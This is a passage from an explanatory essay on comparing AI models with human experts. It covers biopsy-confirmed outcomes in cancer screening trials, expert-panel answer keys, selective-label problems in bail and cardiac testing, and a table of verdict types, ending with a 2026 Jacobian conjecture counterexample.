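| Clinician only | 300 | 12 | 288 |
| Neither | 9,200 | 8 | 9,192 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of people with the disease whom a judge flags. The model flags 70 of the 90 cancers, or 77.8%, and the clinician flags 52, or 57.8%. *Specificity* is the share of people without the disease whom a judge does not flag. It is 95.7% for the model and 95.5% for the clinician.

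As in the earlier yes-or-no example, the model's entire lead, 18 cancers, comes from the disputed cases in the two middle rows. If the two judges were equally good, each would be equally likely to be the one that caught any of the 42 cancers in those rows, and chance would produce a split as uneven as 30 to 12 less than 1% of the time.

In this example the model also raises 18 fewer false alarms, so it is better in both respects. Suppose instead that it had recalled 900 patients on its own to find the same 30 cancers. It would still find 18 more cancers than the clinician, but it would also raise 582 more false alarms. Biopsies can establish both numbers, but not whether the extra cancers found are worth the extra false alarms.

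An *interval cancer* is one that doctors diagnose after a screening found nothing and before the next screening is due. The reader missed some of these cancers on the scan, while others grew afterwards. Researchers need to count them because otherwise a program that recalls nobody would appear to miss nothing. Most studies use old scans, so patients whom only the model would have recalled had no biopsy at the time. Their cancers count only if doctors diagnose them during follow-up.

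### Mammograms

The best-known early study of this kind is *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening*, which McKinney, Sieniek and colleagues at Google published in January 2020. They ran their program on old mammograms and compared its decisions with the ones radiologists had made in ordinary practice. The British test set covered 25,856 women, according to FE News, and the American one covered about 3,100.

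The researchers counted a woman as having cancer if a biopsy confirmed it within 39 months of her screening in Britain or 27 months in the United States. Britain screens women every three years, and the researchers assumed a two-year interval for the United States. The extra three months allowed time for the next screening to reveal cancers that the earlier one had missed.

In the American data, the program's false-positive rate was 5.7 percentage points lower than the radiologists', and its rate of missed cancers was 9.4 points lower. In the British data, the differences were 1.2 and 2.7 points. The British test set included 414 women with cancer, so the program missed about eleven fewer cancers than the radiologists did.

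In those British figures, the program did better than the first radiologist to read each scan. In Britain a second radiologist also reads it, often knowing the first one's opinion, and the two settle any disagreement, sometimes with the help of a third. The program was no worse than the second reader or the joint decision, within a margin the researchers had chosen, but it wasn't shown to be better than either.

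McKinney and colleagues also had six American radiologists read 500 of the American cases. They compared the radiologists with the program using the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the program or radiologist gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with cancer than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The program scored 0.740 and the average radiologist scored 0.625. Both figures are low partly because the sample contained an unusually large share of women whose scans had led to a biopsy. The radiologists also knew that no patient depended on their answers, which may have made them less careful than usual.

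The program and the radiologists made different mistakes. The paper shows one cancer that the program found and all six radiologists missed, and another that all six found and the program missed.

### Lung scans

In *End-to-end lung cancer screening with three-dimensional deep learning* (2019), Ardila, Kiraly and colleagues tested another Google program on CT scans from the National Lung Screening Trial, a large American study. They trained it on biopsy-confirmed cancers, so it learned more from outcomes than from radiologists' opinions. Ridley reports in *Google AI accurately assesses CT lung screening scans* that six radiologists with an average of eight years' experience then read some of the scans.

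In one comparison, covering 507 patients, the program and six radiologists judged a single scan per patient, and only the radiologists had the patient's history. The program outperformed all six, with a false-positive rate 11 percentage points lower and a rate of missed cancers 5 points lower. In the other comparison, covering 308 patients, the program and the radiologists could also see the previous scan, and they did about equally well. Radiologists routinely compare a scan with an earlier one when they have it, because growth is a sign of cancer. The program was therefore shown to be better on a patient's first scan, but not on later ones.

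Ardila and colleagues also ran the program on all 6,716 scans they had set aside for testing. They estimated how the trial's own radiologists would have done by applying a later grading standard to what those radiologists had written down. The result depends heavily on how long one waits:

| Cancer diagnosed within | Radiologists' sensitivity | Program's sensitivity | Radiologists' specificity | Program's specificity |
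|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 77.9% | 83.7% | 90.1% | 95.0% |
| Two years | 54.2% | 64.7% | 90.1% | 95.2% |

The scans and the decisions are the same in both rows. Adding a second year of follow-up lowered the radiologists' sensitivity by almost 24 points, because every cancer they had not flagged that surfaced in that year counted as a miss. Some of those tumors may have been invisible at the time of the scan. A sensitivity figure therefore means little without its follow-up period. The program's higher sensitivity was statistically significant only with two years of follow-up.

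In an earlier version of the work, *Improving the specificity of lung cancer screening CT using deep learning* (Ardila, Choi and colleagues, 2018), radiologists reviewed the disputed cases and thought the program might be better at telling scars from early cancers.

In June 2026, Peeters, Obreja and colleagues published a larger comparison, *Benchmarking of AI and Radiologists for Indeterminate Lung Nodule Malignancy Risk Estimation*. They ran a contest for programs that judge whether lung nodules, small spots in the lung, are cancer. They focused on nodules between 5 and 15 millimeters across, which are hard to classify. The programs were trained on American scans and tested on scans from three European screening trials.

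The winning program and 65 radiologists judged 300 nodules, 100 malignant and 200 benign. The program's AUC was 0.78 and the radiologists' average was 0.70. When Peeters and colleagues set the program to match the radiologists' specificity, it correctly classified 12% more of the malignant nodules. When they matched sensitivity instead, it raised 20% fewer false alarms. These matched comparisons are more informative than the AUCs because the radiologists sorted nodules into only three levels of risk, which can lower an AUC.

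This is strong evidence that the program beats the average radiologist on single scans of difficult nodules. The result may overstate the program's lead somewhat, because Peeters and colleagues chose it for having the top score on a set of nodules that included those 300, and a top score is usually partly luck. An average over 65 radiologists also doesn't show how the program compares with the best of them.

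### Knee pain that the grades missed

A biopsy can show that a radiologist misread a scan. *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (Pierson, Cutler and colleagues, 2021) used an outcome to test the scale radiologists use to grade knee arthritis. They grade each knee from 0 to 4 based on signs such as bony growths and narrowed joints. Black patients in the United States report more pain than white patients whose knees have the same grade. The extra pain might come from something outside the knee, such as stress, or from damage that an X-ray shows but the grades miss.

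Pierson and colleagues trained a neural network to predict each patient's own pain score from the X-ray alone. They then measured how much of the pain gap between Black patients and others the predictions could account for. If Black patients reported 10 points more pain on average, but only 5.7 points more than other patients with the same predicted severity, the predictions would account for 43% of the gap. The network's predictions did account for 43% in patients it had not trained on, compared with 9% for the radiologists' grades.

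The network's only input was the X-ray, so the image must contain information about pain that the grades leave out. Training a network to reproduce the grades would not have rewarded it for finding that information.

The result counts against the grades as a guide to pain, but it doesn't show that the radiologists applied the scale badly. The network might also have used clues unrelated to joint damage. For example, an X-ray can reveal a patient's weight, which is related to pain. One way to test this is to check whether the predictions still work among patients of similar weight and background. Only the patient can report pain, so no biopsy could replace the patients' reports. The reports are still an independent check on the radiologists, since the patients were not grading X-rays.

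### Language models and the final diagnosis

The best recent test of a language model against physicians on real patients comes from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, of a physician, used the records of 76 randomly selected emergency patients who went on to be admitted. The model was o1, which OpenAI had released in December 2024. The procedure was as follows:

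1. Two senior physicians separately read each patient's whole record, including later visits, and wrote down the final diagnosis. They settled their differences in person.
2. The model and two other physicians received only what the record contained at three earlier moments: when a nurse first assessed the patient, when an emergency physician had finished the examination, and on admission to a ward or intensive care. At each moment they listed up to five possible diagnoses.
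3. Software put all the lists in the same format to hide who had written them.
4. The two senior physicians scored every list against the final diagnosis. They also guessed whether a person or a model had written it, and for 84% and 94% of the lists, respectively, they answered that they couldn't tell.

The table gives the share of patients for whom each list contained the right diagnosis or one very close to it.

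| Moment | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assessment by a nurse | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency physician's examination | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| On admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

Across 76 patients, o1 led Physician 1 by nine patients at the first assessment and by two on admission. Judged by the outcomes, the model did better when there was little information and was about level with the better physician by admission.

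The final diagnosis is less independent than a biopsy because two physicians made it from a chart. They knew what happened to the patient later, but they also decided which answers were close enough to that diagnosis. Before discussion, they gave a list the same score only 54% of the time. Hiding the source of the lists should have kept them from deliberately favoring either side, but it can't correct an error in the final diagnosis, a weakness this study shares with others that rely on expert panels.

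The comparison was also limited to two specialists in internal medicine, who had only text and could not see or question the patient. A 2024 preprint of the study was titled *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*. The version in *Science* dropped the word "superhuman", and two physicians are too few to represent the best available. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey adds that the test covered second opinions, not real-time decisions or patient management. An emergency physician often has to decide how urgently to treat someone before knowing the diagnosis.

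Brodeur and colleagues also gave o1-preview, an early version of the model, 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which prints the final diagnosis with each case. The model's list of possible diagnoses included the right one in 78.3% of the cases, and its first suggestion was right in 52%. On 101 of the cases, it did better than physicians from an earlier study. The model could have seen some of the published answers in training, but it did about as well on cases published after its training data ended. It scored 73.5% on those and 79.8% on the earlier ones, a difference that chance could easily explain.

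The advantage of o1-preview did not extend to every task. In a set of teaching cases, the researchers counted how many of the diagnoses that would be dangerous to overlook each list included. On this measure, o1-preview was not significantly better than the physicians or the older model GPT-4.

In October 2026 Microsoft reported a larger lead. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) reports that the company's system works through a case step by step by simulating a panel of clinical experts, and that it was more than twice as accurate as general physicians. It diagnosed 83% of the complex cases correctly, according to WFMD's *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026). The test was a simulation, and the comparison was with generalists. In practice a generalist would send many such patients to a specialist, so the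 result doesn't show that the system beats the doctors who would normally make these diagnoses.

In all these studies, the model's answers had no effect on the patients' care. The results can show who was right about the disease, but not what would have happened if doctors had acted on those answers. To find that out, researchers have to let the model influence care for some patients and not for others.

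### The Swedish screening trial

The MASAI trial did this for breast cancer screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the trial's full results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, an AI system first rated the risk for each mammogram, then sent it to one or two radiologists depending on the rating. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

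MASAI compared radiologists who had AI support with pairs of radiologists who did not. It did not test AI alone, and in both groups radiologists decided which women to recall. The trial can't show whether the system or the radiologist was right when they disagreed.

| Result | Radiologists with AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
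| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The numbers of women come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant. The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the margin of error ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided before the trial that AI support would pass if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, so it passed narrowly. This shows that AI support was not much worse on the trial's main outcome, but doesn't show whether it was better.

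Earlier results had shown that AI support cut radiologists' reading work by 44% and raised the number of cancers found by 29%, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity*. Equal results with much less reading would be reason enough for a health service short of radiologists to adopt the system. Whether it helps patients more than standard reading depends on what the additional cancers were.

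### Finding more cancers and helping more patients

Some cancers grow so slowly that the person would die of something else before the cancer caused symptoms. Finding one is *overdiagnosis*. The patient gets surgery, drugs or radiation without any benefit. Overdiagnosis is different from a false alarm, because a biopsy confirms that the cancer is real. In every study described so far, a judge who finds such a cancer gets credit for a correct answer.

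*Korea's Thyroid-Cancer "Epidemic"* (Ahn, Kim and Welch, 2014) reported that after ultrasound screening of the thyroid became common in South Korea, doctors diagnosed thyroid cancer at fifteen times the 1993 rate, but deaths from the disease hardly changed. The people reading the scans were right that these patients had cancer, but most of the additional diagnoses apparently did the patients no good.

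In the invented example, the model alone found 30 cancers and the clinician alone found 12. If 18 of the model's 30 would never have caused harm and all of the clinician's 12 would have, the two judges helped the same number of patients, but the model also sent 18 others into unnecessary treatment. The biopsy results would be the same if all 30 had been harmful.

The MASAI figures are consistent with this possibility. They imply about 338 cancers found at screening and 82 interval cancers in the AI group, compared with 262 and 93 in the standard group. The AI group had about 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, for a total of about 420 against 355. Randomly chosen groups of this size should have similar numbers of tumors, and chance alone would rarely produce a gap of 65. Much of the difference probably comes from cancers that AI support found early, while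 similar ones in the standard group had not yet surfaced, and from some that would never have surfaced.

Sensitivity can't separate these two kinds of cancer, and overdiagnosis even raises it, because each overdiagnosed cancer counts as one that screening caught. Survival after diagnosis is no better a measure. If a woman would die of breast cancer at 70 whatever her doctors did, diagnosing her at 64 instead of 67 increases her survival after diagnosis from three years to six, but she doesn't live any longer.

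Several other outcomes do bear on the objection, especially in a randomized trial:

- **Interval cancers, above all large or aggressive ones.** These did cause symptoms or otherwise come to light, so a fall in their number means that screening caught tumors that mattered.
- **Cancers found at the next screening.** If AI support only found tumors earlier, the AI group should have fewer left to find the next time.
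- **The total number of cancers after many years.** Tumors found early should eventually appear in the other group too. An excess that never disappears is an estimate of overdiagnosis, provided that both groups have the same screening afterwards.
- **Deaths.** Fewer deaths from the disease would show that earlier detection saved lives, and deaths from all causes would also include any that the treatment brought about.

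The first of these favors AI support in MASAI. The AI group had 75 invasive interval cancers against 89 in the control group, 38 against 48 that had grown beyond two centimeters or spread into nearby tissue, and 43 against 59 of the types that tend to be more aggressive. Sensitivity also rose for invasive cancers but not for *in situ* cancers, which have not spread beyond where they began and are a common source of overdiagnosis. But the differences in interval cancers are small, and Gommers and colleagues present these breakdowns only as a description. The results make it less likely that the additional cancers were mostly harmless, but they don't show how many were.

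Trials have shown that CT screening for lung cancer reduces deaths, by 20 to 43% according to the figures Ardila and colleagues cite. Radiologists read the scans in those trials, so the reduction comes from the cancers that radiologists found. The additional cancers a program finds may be less worth treating, since they could include more slow-growing tumors.

Comparing deaths would answer the objection most directly, but it requires enormous trials. Suppose that 3 in 1,000 women would die of breast cancer within ten years under standard reading, and that AI support would prevent a tenth of those deaths. A trial would need about 250,000 women in each group, nearly five times as many as MASAI had, for the expected difference in deaths to reach two standard errors. Researchers will usually have to compare advanced cancers instead, which are more common and appear sooner, and assume that preventing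 them also prevents deaths.

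## When the reference is a panel of experts or the outcome is missing

Doctors grade the damage diabetes does to the retina by comparing a photograph with a written scale. No biopsy can confirm the grade, so researchers scoring a program on this task have to ask more doctors. For other tasks, an outcome would show whether a judgment was right, but it exists for only some people because a doctor chose whom to test or a judge chose whom to release. Either situation can make a model look better or worse than it is.

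### How adjudication works

*Adjudication* means settling a case by having further experts review it, often together and with more information than the first judges had. A careful version goes like this:

1. Several experts grade every case separately, without seeing one another's grades.
2. The organizers pick out the cases on which the grades differ.
3. The experts look at those cases again and show each other what they based their grades on.
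4. They continue until they agree, or they take a final vote.

Researchers often take a majority vote without discussion, which is cheaper and removes much of the noise. But if one of three experts notices a faint spot that the other two miss, that expert is outvoted. In a discussion, the same expert can point it out and change the result.

### Two answer keys for the same eyes

In *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016) trained a Google program on 128,175 retinal photographs to find *referable* disease, meaning damage serious enough to send the patient to a specialist. The reference in the larger of their two tests was a vote by eight ophthalmologists, who separately graded 8,788 usable photographs. An image counted as referable if at least half of them said so. The program's AUC was 0.991. At one cutoff, it flagged 90.3% of the referable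 images and cleared 98.1% of the others.

All eight ophthalmologists agreed on 85.6% of the images that the vote classed as not referable, but on only 19.6% of the referable ones. The answer key was therefore less certain for images with referable disease. Gulshan and colleagues warn that the program might do worse on subtle signs that most ophthalmologists would miss. Their test could not detect this, because a program that caught such a sign would have been marked wrong. The paper also plots the eight ophthalmologists' scores beside the program's, but the ophthalmologists had an advantage because their own votes helped make up the answer key.

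In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) then compared a vote with adjudication. Three retina specialists separately graded 1,813 usable photographs on a five-step scale from no disease to the most advanced stage. They discussed every image they had graded differently until they reached a consensus.

The consensus differed from the specialists' majority vote on 113 images and was more severe on 97 of them. The majority vote graded 58 of the 125 mild cases as healthy and missed 25 of the 210 cases that the consensus graded moderate or worse. Individually, the specialists caught between 74% and 82% of those 210 cases.

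The new answer key also changed the programs' scores. The table gives the AUC for detecting moderate or worse disease.

| Program | Scored against the vote | Scored against the consensus |
|---|---|---|
| The 2016 design | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| The same design with sharper images | 0.978 | 0.960 |
| The full new program | 0.986 | 0.986 |

The final round of improvements added 0.008 when measured against the vote and 0.026 when measured against the consensus. A developer might have thought the smaller gain too little to bother with. Part of the difference may arise because the researchers chose the new program's settings using 3,737 other images that specialists had adjudicated in the same way.

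A specialist also reviewed the 193 images on which the consensus differed from a separate vote by three ophthalmologists. The specialist attributed 69 of these disagreements to missed microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels) and 39 to artifacts, such as dust on the lens that looked like disease. A specialist can find mistakes like these by looking at the photograph again.

Other grades changed because the specialists found gray areas in the written scale and agreed on more precise definitions as they went along. These changes reflected a new rule rather than a discovery about the eye, so a program could lose marks for following the older rule. An evaluator can separate the two kinds of change by asking the panel to record, for each changed grade, whether someone saw something new or the group changed a definition.

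On the five-step scale, the program agreed with the consensus about as well as the individual doctors did. Its weighted kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and larger disagreements lower the score more, was 0.84. The ophthalmologists scored 0.80 to 0.84 and the specialists 0.80 to 0.91, although the specialists had helped to reach the consensus. This is good evidence that the program was about as accurate as a single doctor, but not that it was more accurate.

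### Mistakes that were not mistakes

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs that researchers use to test image-recognition programs. Each program has to choose from a thousand categories, and the original answer key allowed one label per picture. Researchers later reviewed 20,000 of the pictures and listed every label they considered correct. A large Google model still made 676 mistakes when graded against the expanded labels.

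In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) had a panel of five go through all 676. For one picture of a yellow car with no taxi sign, the model had answered "taxi". The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background, searched for pictures of its taxis, and found the same kind of car with the same style of license plate, so they decided the model was right.

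Of the 676 mistakes, 298 no longer counted because the model was right, the answer key was wrong or the picture was unclear. This raised the model's accuracy from 96.3% to 97.9%. About 40% of the remaining 378 mistakes were obvious, such as mistaking pieces of dough for a jigsaw puzzle.

The taxi case is convincing because the panel found evidence that the original labelers had not used. But the panel could see the model's answer and confidence, which may have made them more willing to accept a doubtful answer. The panel also reviewed only the cases that counted against the model, which can inflate its score a good deal.

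Suppose that 50 labels in a set of 1,000 are wrong. The model gives the right answer on 20 of those cases and repeats the wrong label on the other 30. It also makes 40 mistakes where the label is right, so it disagrees with the labels 60 times and scores 94%. If a panel reviews only those 60 disagreements and decides every one correctly, the model gains 20 cases and its score rises to 96%. Its true accuracy is 93%, because it was also wrong on the 30 cases where it repeated the wrong label, which the panel didn't review. The review therefore moves the score further from the true accuracy.

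Vasudevan and colleagues acknowledge that they never checked pictures where the models agreed with a wrong label. To catch these errors, the panel should also review a random sample of the cases where the model and the label agree. In the example, a sample of 200 would contain about six shared errors, enough to show that the corrected score was too high. The panel should see the competing answers without knowing which is the model's.

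The same imbalance affects their comparison with people. An earlier panel had reviewed the answers of both people and models, but the new panel rechecked only the models' rejected answers. On 1,000 of the pictures, the best human labeler scored 97.4% by the new key, the Google model 97.8% and a second model 98.6%. The Google model's lead over the person was about four pictures, and the second model's was about twelve. On pictures of objects, as opposed to animals and other organisms, the person was still slightly ahead of both models.

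The work also has to continue as models improve. The second model gave 198 answers that no panel had reviewed, and 92 of them turned out to be correct or to involve a faulty label. A better model will tend to be scored too low if the answer key was built from older models' answers.

### When a panel is more than another opinion

A panel's verdict deserves more weight than the labels it replaces if the panel had better evidence. The retina specialists worked from the same kind of flat photographs as everyone else. They could judge swelling only from deposits visible in the photographs, and Krause and colleagues say a scan showing the retina in depth would be a better guide. By contrast, the physicians who set the final diagnoses in Brodeur and colleagues' emergency-room study could read each patient's later records.

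A panel is also more credible if its members didn't know whose answer they were judging, as in that study, and if they formed their first opinions separately. When three experts agree only after a discussion, two of them may have given way to the third, and their agreement would then count as one piece of evidence rather than three. A study should therefore publish the grades from before the discussion, as Krause and colleagues did.

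None of this exposes an error that the whole panel shares. The retina specialists discussed only the images on which they differed, so an image that all three wrongly judged healthy was recorded as healthy in the answer key. Suppose a faint sign of disease appears in 100 eyes and each specialist overlooks it 80% of the time, independently of the others. All three will overlook it in about 51 of those eyes. If nobody taught them that the sign matters, they will overlook it in all 100, and a program that recognizes it will be scored as raising 100 false alarms.

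Panel members can agree closely and still share a misconception. An evaluator can catch oversights by asking the panel to review again the cases where the model contradicts a unanimous grade. To catch a shared misconception, the evaluator needs a different source of evidence for at least some cases, such as another kind of scan or several years of follow-up. A panel of ethicists could share a moral error just as the chess manuals shared Kling and Horwitz's mistake.

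### Outcomes that exist for only some people

*The Selective Labels Problem* describes *selective labels*, which are outcomes that can be observed only if someone makes a particular decision. In its example, we can find out whether a defendant would miss a court date only if a judge releases them on bail. The defendants with known outcomes are not a random sample, because the judge chose whom to release.

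Suppose 200 defendants have identical files. Half have relatives in the courtroom who promise to bring them back to court, but the files don't mention this. The judge releases that half and jails the rest.

| Defendants | Number | Judge's decision | Would miss court if released | Recorded as missing court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With relatives present | 100 | Release | 10 | 10 |
| Without relatives present | 100 | Jail | 50 | No outcome |
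| All with this file | 200 | | 60 (30%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |

A model that learns from the recorded outcomes will estimate a 10% risk for such a file and recommend releasing all 200. An evaluator who tests it on released defendants will find its estimate exactly right. A court would discover the other 50 missed court dates only after following the model's advice. Collecting more records from the same judge would not help.

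An accuracy figure that covers only the cases people let through is a warning sign in a study. Some researchers fill in the missing outcomes. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes relying on the experts' decisions where they are consistent. This is reasonable if the experts are right when they agree, but it can't help show that a model is better than they are, because it counts their shared errors as correct answers.

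### Bail: using the more lenient judges

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues found a partial solution using bail cases from New York City. Judges there differ in how many defendants they release, but chance largely determines which judge gets which case. With invented numbers, the method works like this:

1. Take 1,000 cases from lenient judges and 1,000 from strict ones. The lenient judges release 900 defendants, of whom 135 miss court. The strict judges release 800, of whom 104 miss court.
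2. Have the model pick the 100 riskiest of the 900 defendants whom the lenient judges released, and treat those 100 as jailed.
3. Count how many of the 100 missed court. Every one of them has a recorded outcome, because they were all really free. Say it was 45.
4. Compare the results. The model's choices leave 800 people free and 90 missed court dates, against 104 for the strict judges, who also left 800 free.

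The method doesn't require guessing what a jailed person would have done, but it can test only a model that jails more people than the lenient judges do. It also tests the model's choices combined with those of the lenient judges, who had already jailed 100 people, perhaps for reasons that weren't in the files. A good result therefore shows that the model chooses the next people to jail better than strict judges do, but not that it could replace judges altogether.

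Kleinberg and colleagues also found that judges released nearly half of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released failed to appear. In their simulations, following the model could cut crime (including failure to appear) by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% with no more crime. These larger figures are less certain than the comparison between judges because they assume that jailed defendants would have behaved much like released ones with similar files, and the table above shows how that assumption can fail.

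A judge may also have had a goal other than making sure defendants come to court. If a judge jails a man because his partner is afraid of him, the decision isn't a mistake just because he would have come to court. Kleinberg and colleagues partly addressed this by checking other outcomes, and the simulated reductions held for every category of crime, including violent crime. They could not check for goals that don't show up in the records.

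### Heart attacks that nobody tested for

In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) faced the same problem with 246,265 emergency department visits at a hospital. Doctors tested for a blocked coronary artery in 2.9% of the visits. The researchers trained a model on the tested patients to predict who would need treatment for a blockage.

The researchers could check the model directly for tested patients. In the tenth of patients with the lowest predicted risk, about 1% of tests led to treatment, compared with 55% in the highest tenth. The researchers estimated that 62% of the tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life saved.

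The model's predictions for untested patients were far too high. In the data set aside for checking, doctors had found 266 blockages. Taken literally, the predictions implied that testing the untested patients the model rated high-risk would reveal 2,738 more, which the researchers considered implausible. Part of the reason was that doctors had looked at electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) that were not in the model's data. When the researchers added these recordings for the patients who had them, the predicted risk fell for all of the highest-risk untested patients. An evaluator who treated the original predictions as facts would have wrongly blamed doctors for missing thousands of blockages.

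Mullainathan and Obermeyer used the model only to identify high-risk untested patients, then checked what had happened to them. Within thirty days, 15.6% of the highest-risk group of untested patients had died, had a dangerous heart rhythm or received a late diagnosis of heart damage, compared with 1.1% of all eligible untested patients. Common guidelines call for considering a test when the risk is 2%.

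These patients were at high risk, but the doctors might have known that and judged them too frail for treatment. To test this, the researchers looked at patients who had not even had an electrocardiogram, a cheap and harmless test that doctors give to almost anyone they suspect of heart trouble. In the highest-risk group of these patients, 4.3% had one of the bad outcomes, which suggests that doctors had overlooked the danger.

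The best evidence came from differences between hospital shifts. Some shifts tested more patients than others, and patients were assigned to shifts largely by chance. High-risk patients who arrived during the shifts that tested most were about a third less likely to die within a year than those who arrived during the shifts that tested least. Across all patients, the researchers found no clear difference. These results support the conclusion, implied by the model's predictions, that doctors were testing too few high-risk patients. They don't show what would happen if doctors tested patients whom no shift would have tested.

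Evaluators in other fields can also look for an outcome that exists for everyone, such as death, even if it's a less direct measure than the missing test result, or for chance variation in who makes the decision. Where neither exists, they can ask the institution to decide a few borderline cases at random, if that is ethical, or limit their claim to the cases with outcomes.

### When cost stood for need

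An outcome can be available for every patient and still measure the wrong thing. American health systems use commercial programs to choose patients for extra care. One widely used program automatically identified patients for enrollment if their scores were in the top 3%, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. The score was meant to reflect how much care a patient needed, but the developers had trained the program to predict how much the patient would cost.

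*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the algorithm's risk scores with patients' actual health. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that the records covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, and that among those rated very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the proportion of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

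The program predicted cost well, but health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients because Black patients had less access to care. A program that predicted every patient's cost perfectly would have had the same bias, so the usual tests of accuracy could not have caught it. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would also have passed a conventional check of the measure itself.

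The fault appears only when an evaluator uses a second measure that is closer to the real aim. Here, that meant checking whether one group was sicker than another at the same score. The researchers and the program's manufacturer then kept the program's design but trained it on a label that combined health with cost. In the manufacturer's national data, this reduced the excess chronic illness among Black patients, compared with white patients with the same scores, by 84%.

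The data could show that the old label had favored white patients, but not how much the new label should depend on health and how much on cost. That depends on whether the extra care is for the sickest patients or for those whose bills it could reduce the most. The health system has to decide that before anyone can say which program judges better.

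## Choosing a verdict that can settle the dispute

The developers of the health program had an outcome for every patient, but it was the wrong one to train on. An evaluator therefore has to check more than whether a verdict exists. The table compares six kinds of verdict on six questions. "Both sides" means the people who back the machine and those who back the experts.

| Verdict | Independent of both sides? | Accepted beforehand? | Covers the disputed cases? | Arrives in time? | Can it be gamed? | Defines success or indicates it? |
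|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete solution | Yes | Yes, once both sides agree on the rules | Every case in its range, none outside | Slow to compute, then instant | Hardly, barring a bug | Defines |
| Machine-checked proof or counterexample | Yes | Yes, if the exact statement came first | Only the exact statement | Finding it may take decades, checking it minutes or days | Through a misworded statement or a bug | Defines |
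| Contest | Yes | Usually | Overall strength, rarely a single move | Hours or days | Yes, through an opponent's blind spot | Defines winning, indicates good moves |
| Later observation | Mostly | If the study fixed its plan first | Only cases that someone followed up | Months or years | Yes, through the choice of measure or follow-up period | Usually indicates |
| Resolved forecast | Yes | If both sides agreed on questions and scoring | Only questions with a clear answer | Days to years | Yes, by copying others' forecasts | Defines what happened, indicates good probabilities |
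| Expert panel | Partly | If both sides accept the panel | Almost any case | Days or weeks | Yes, if the panel knows whose answer is whose | Indicates |

The last column distinguishes verdicts that define success from those that only indicate it. Checkmate defines success in chess because giving mate wins the game. Survival only indicates good care, because some patients die despite excellent treatment and others survive poor treatment.

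The verdicts in the top two rows are the hardest to dispute, but they exist only where someone can state the question exactly. A panel can judge almost any question, but its verdict is the most likely to share the error it is supposed to catch. An evaluator can fix some weaknesses by waiting for a late outcome or paying to follow up more cases.

### Finding an answer and checking it

In 2026, a dispute in mathematics ended almost as soon as someone produced the answer. A polynomial map turns one set of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks space near each point. The Jacobian conjecture had been open since 1939, according to *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026). It held that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere,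 another polynomial map can undo the first, which would mean that no two inputs give the same output.

On July 19, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. It turns three numbers *x*, *y* and *z* into three others:

*f*₁ = (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)

*f*₂ = *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

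*f*₃ = 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The input (0, 0, −1/4) gives (−1/4, 0, 0). Now try (1, −3/2, 13/2). Here *xy* is −3/2, so 1 + *xy* and 4 + 3*xy* are both −1/2:

- *f*₁ = (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(−1/2)(−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- *f*₂ = −3/2 + 3(1/4)(13/2) + 3(9/4)(−1/2) = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- *f*₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

Two different inputs give the same output, so this map has no inverse. The only other check is that the determinant is constant, and a longer but routine calculation shows that it is −2 everywhere.

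Finding the map was much harder. Terence Tao points out in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the determinant of such a map could have terms up to degree 18, and all but the constant must cancel. So about 1,300 equations must hold at once, while each of the three polynomials has at most 120 coefficients to adjust. Trying maps at random would almost certainly never have produced one that works.

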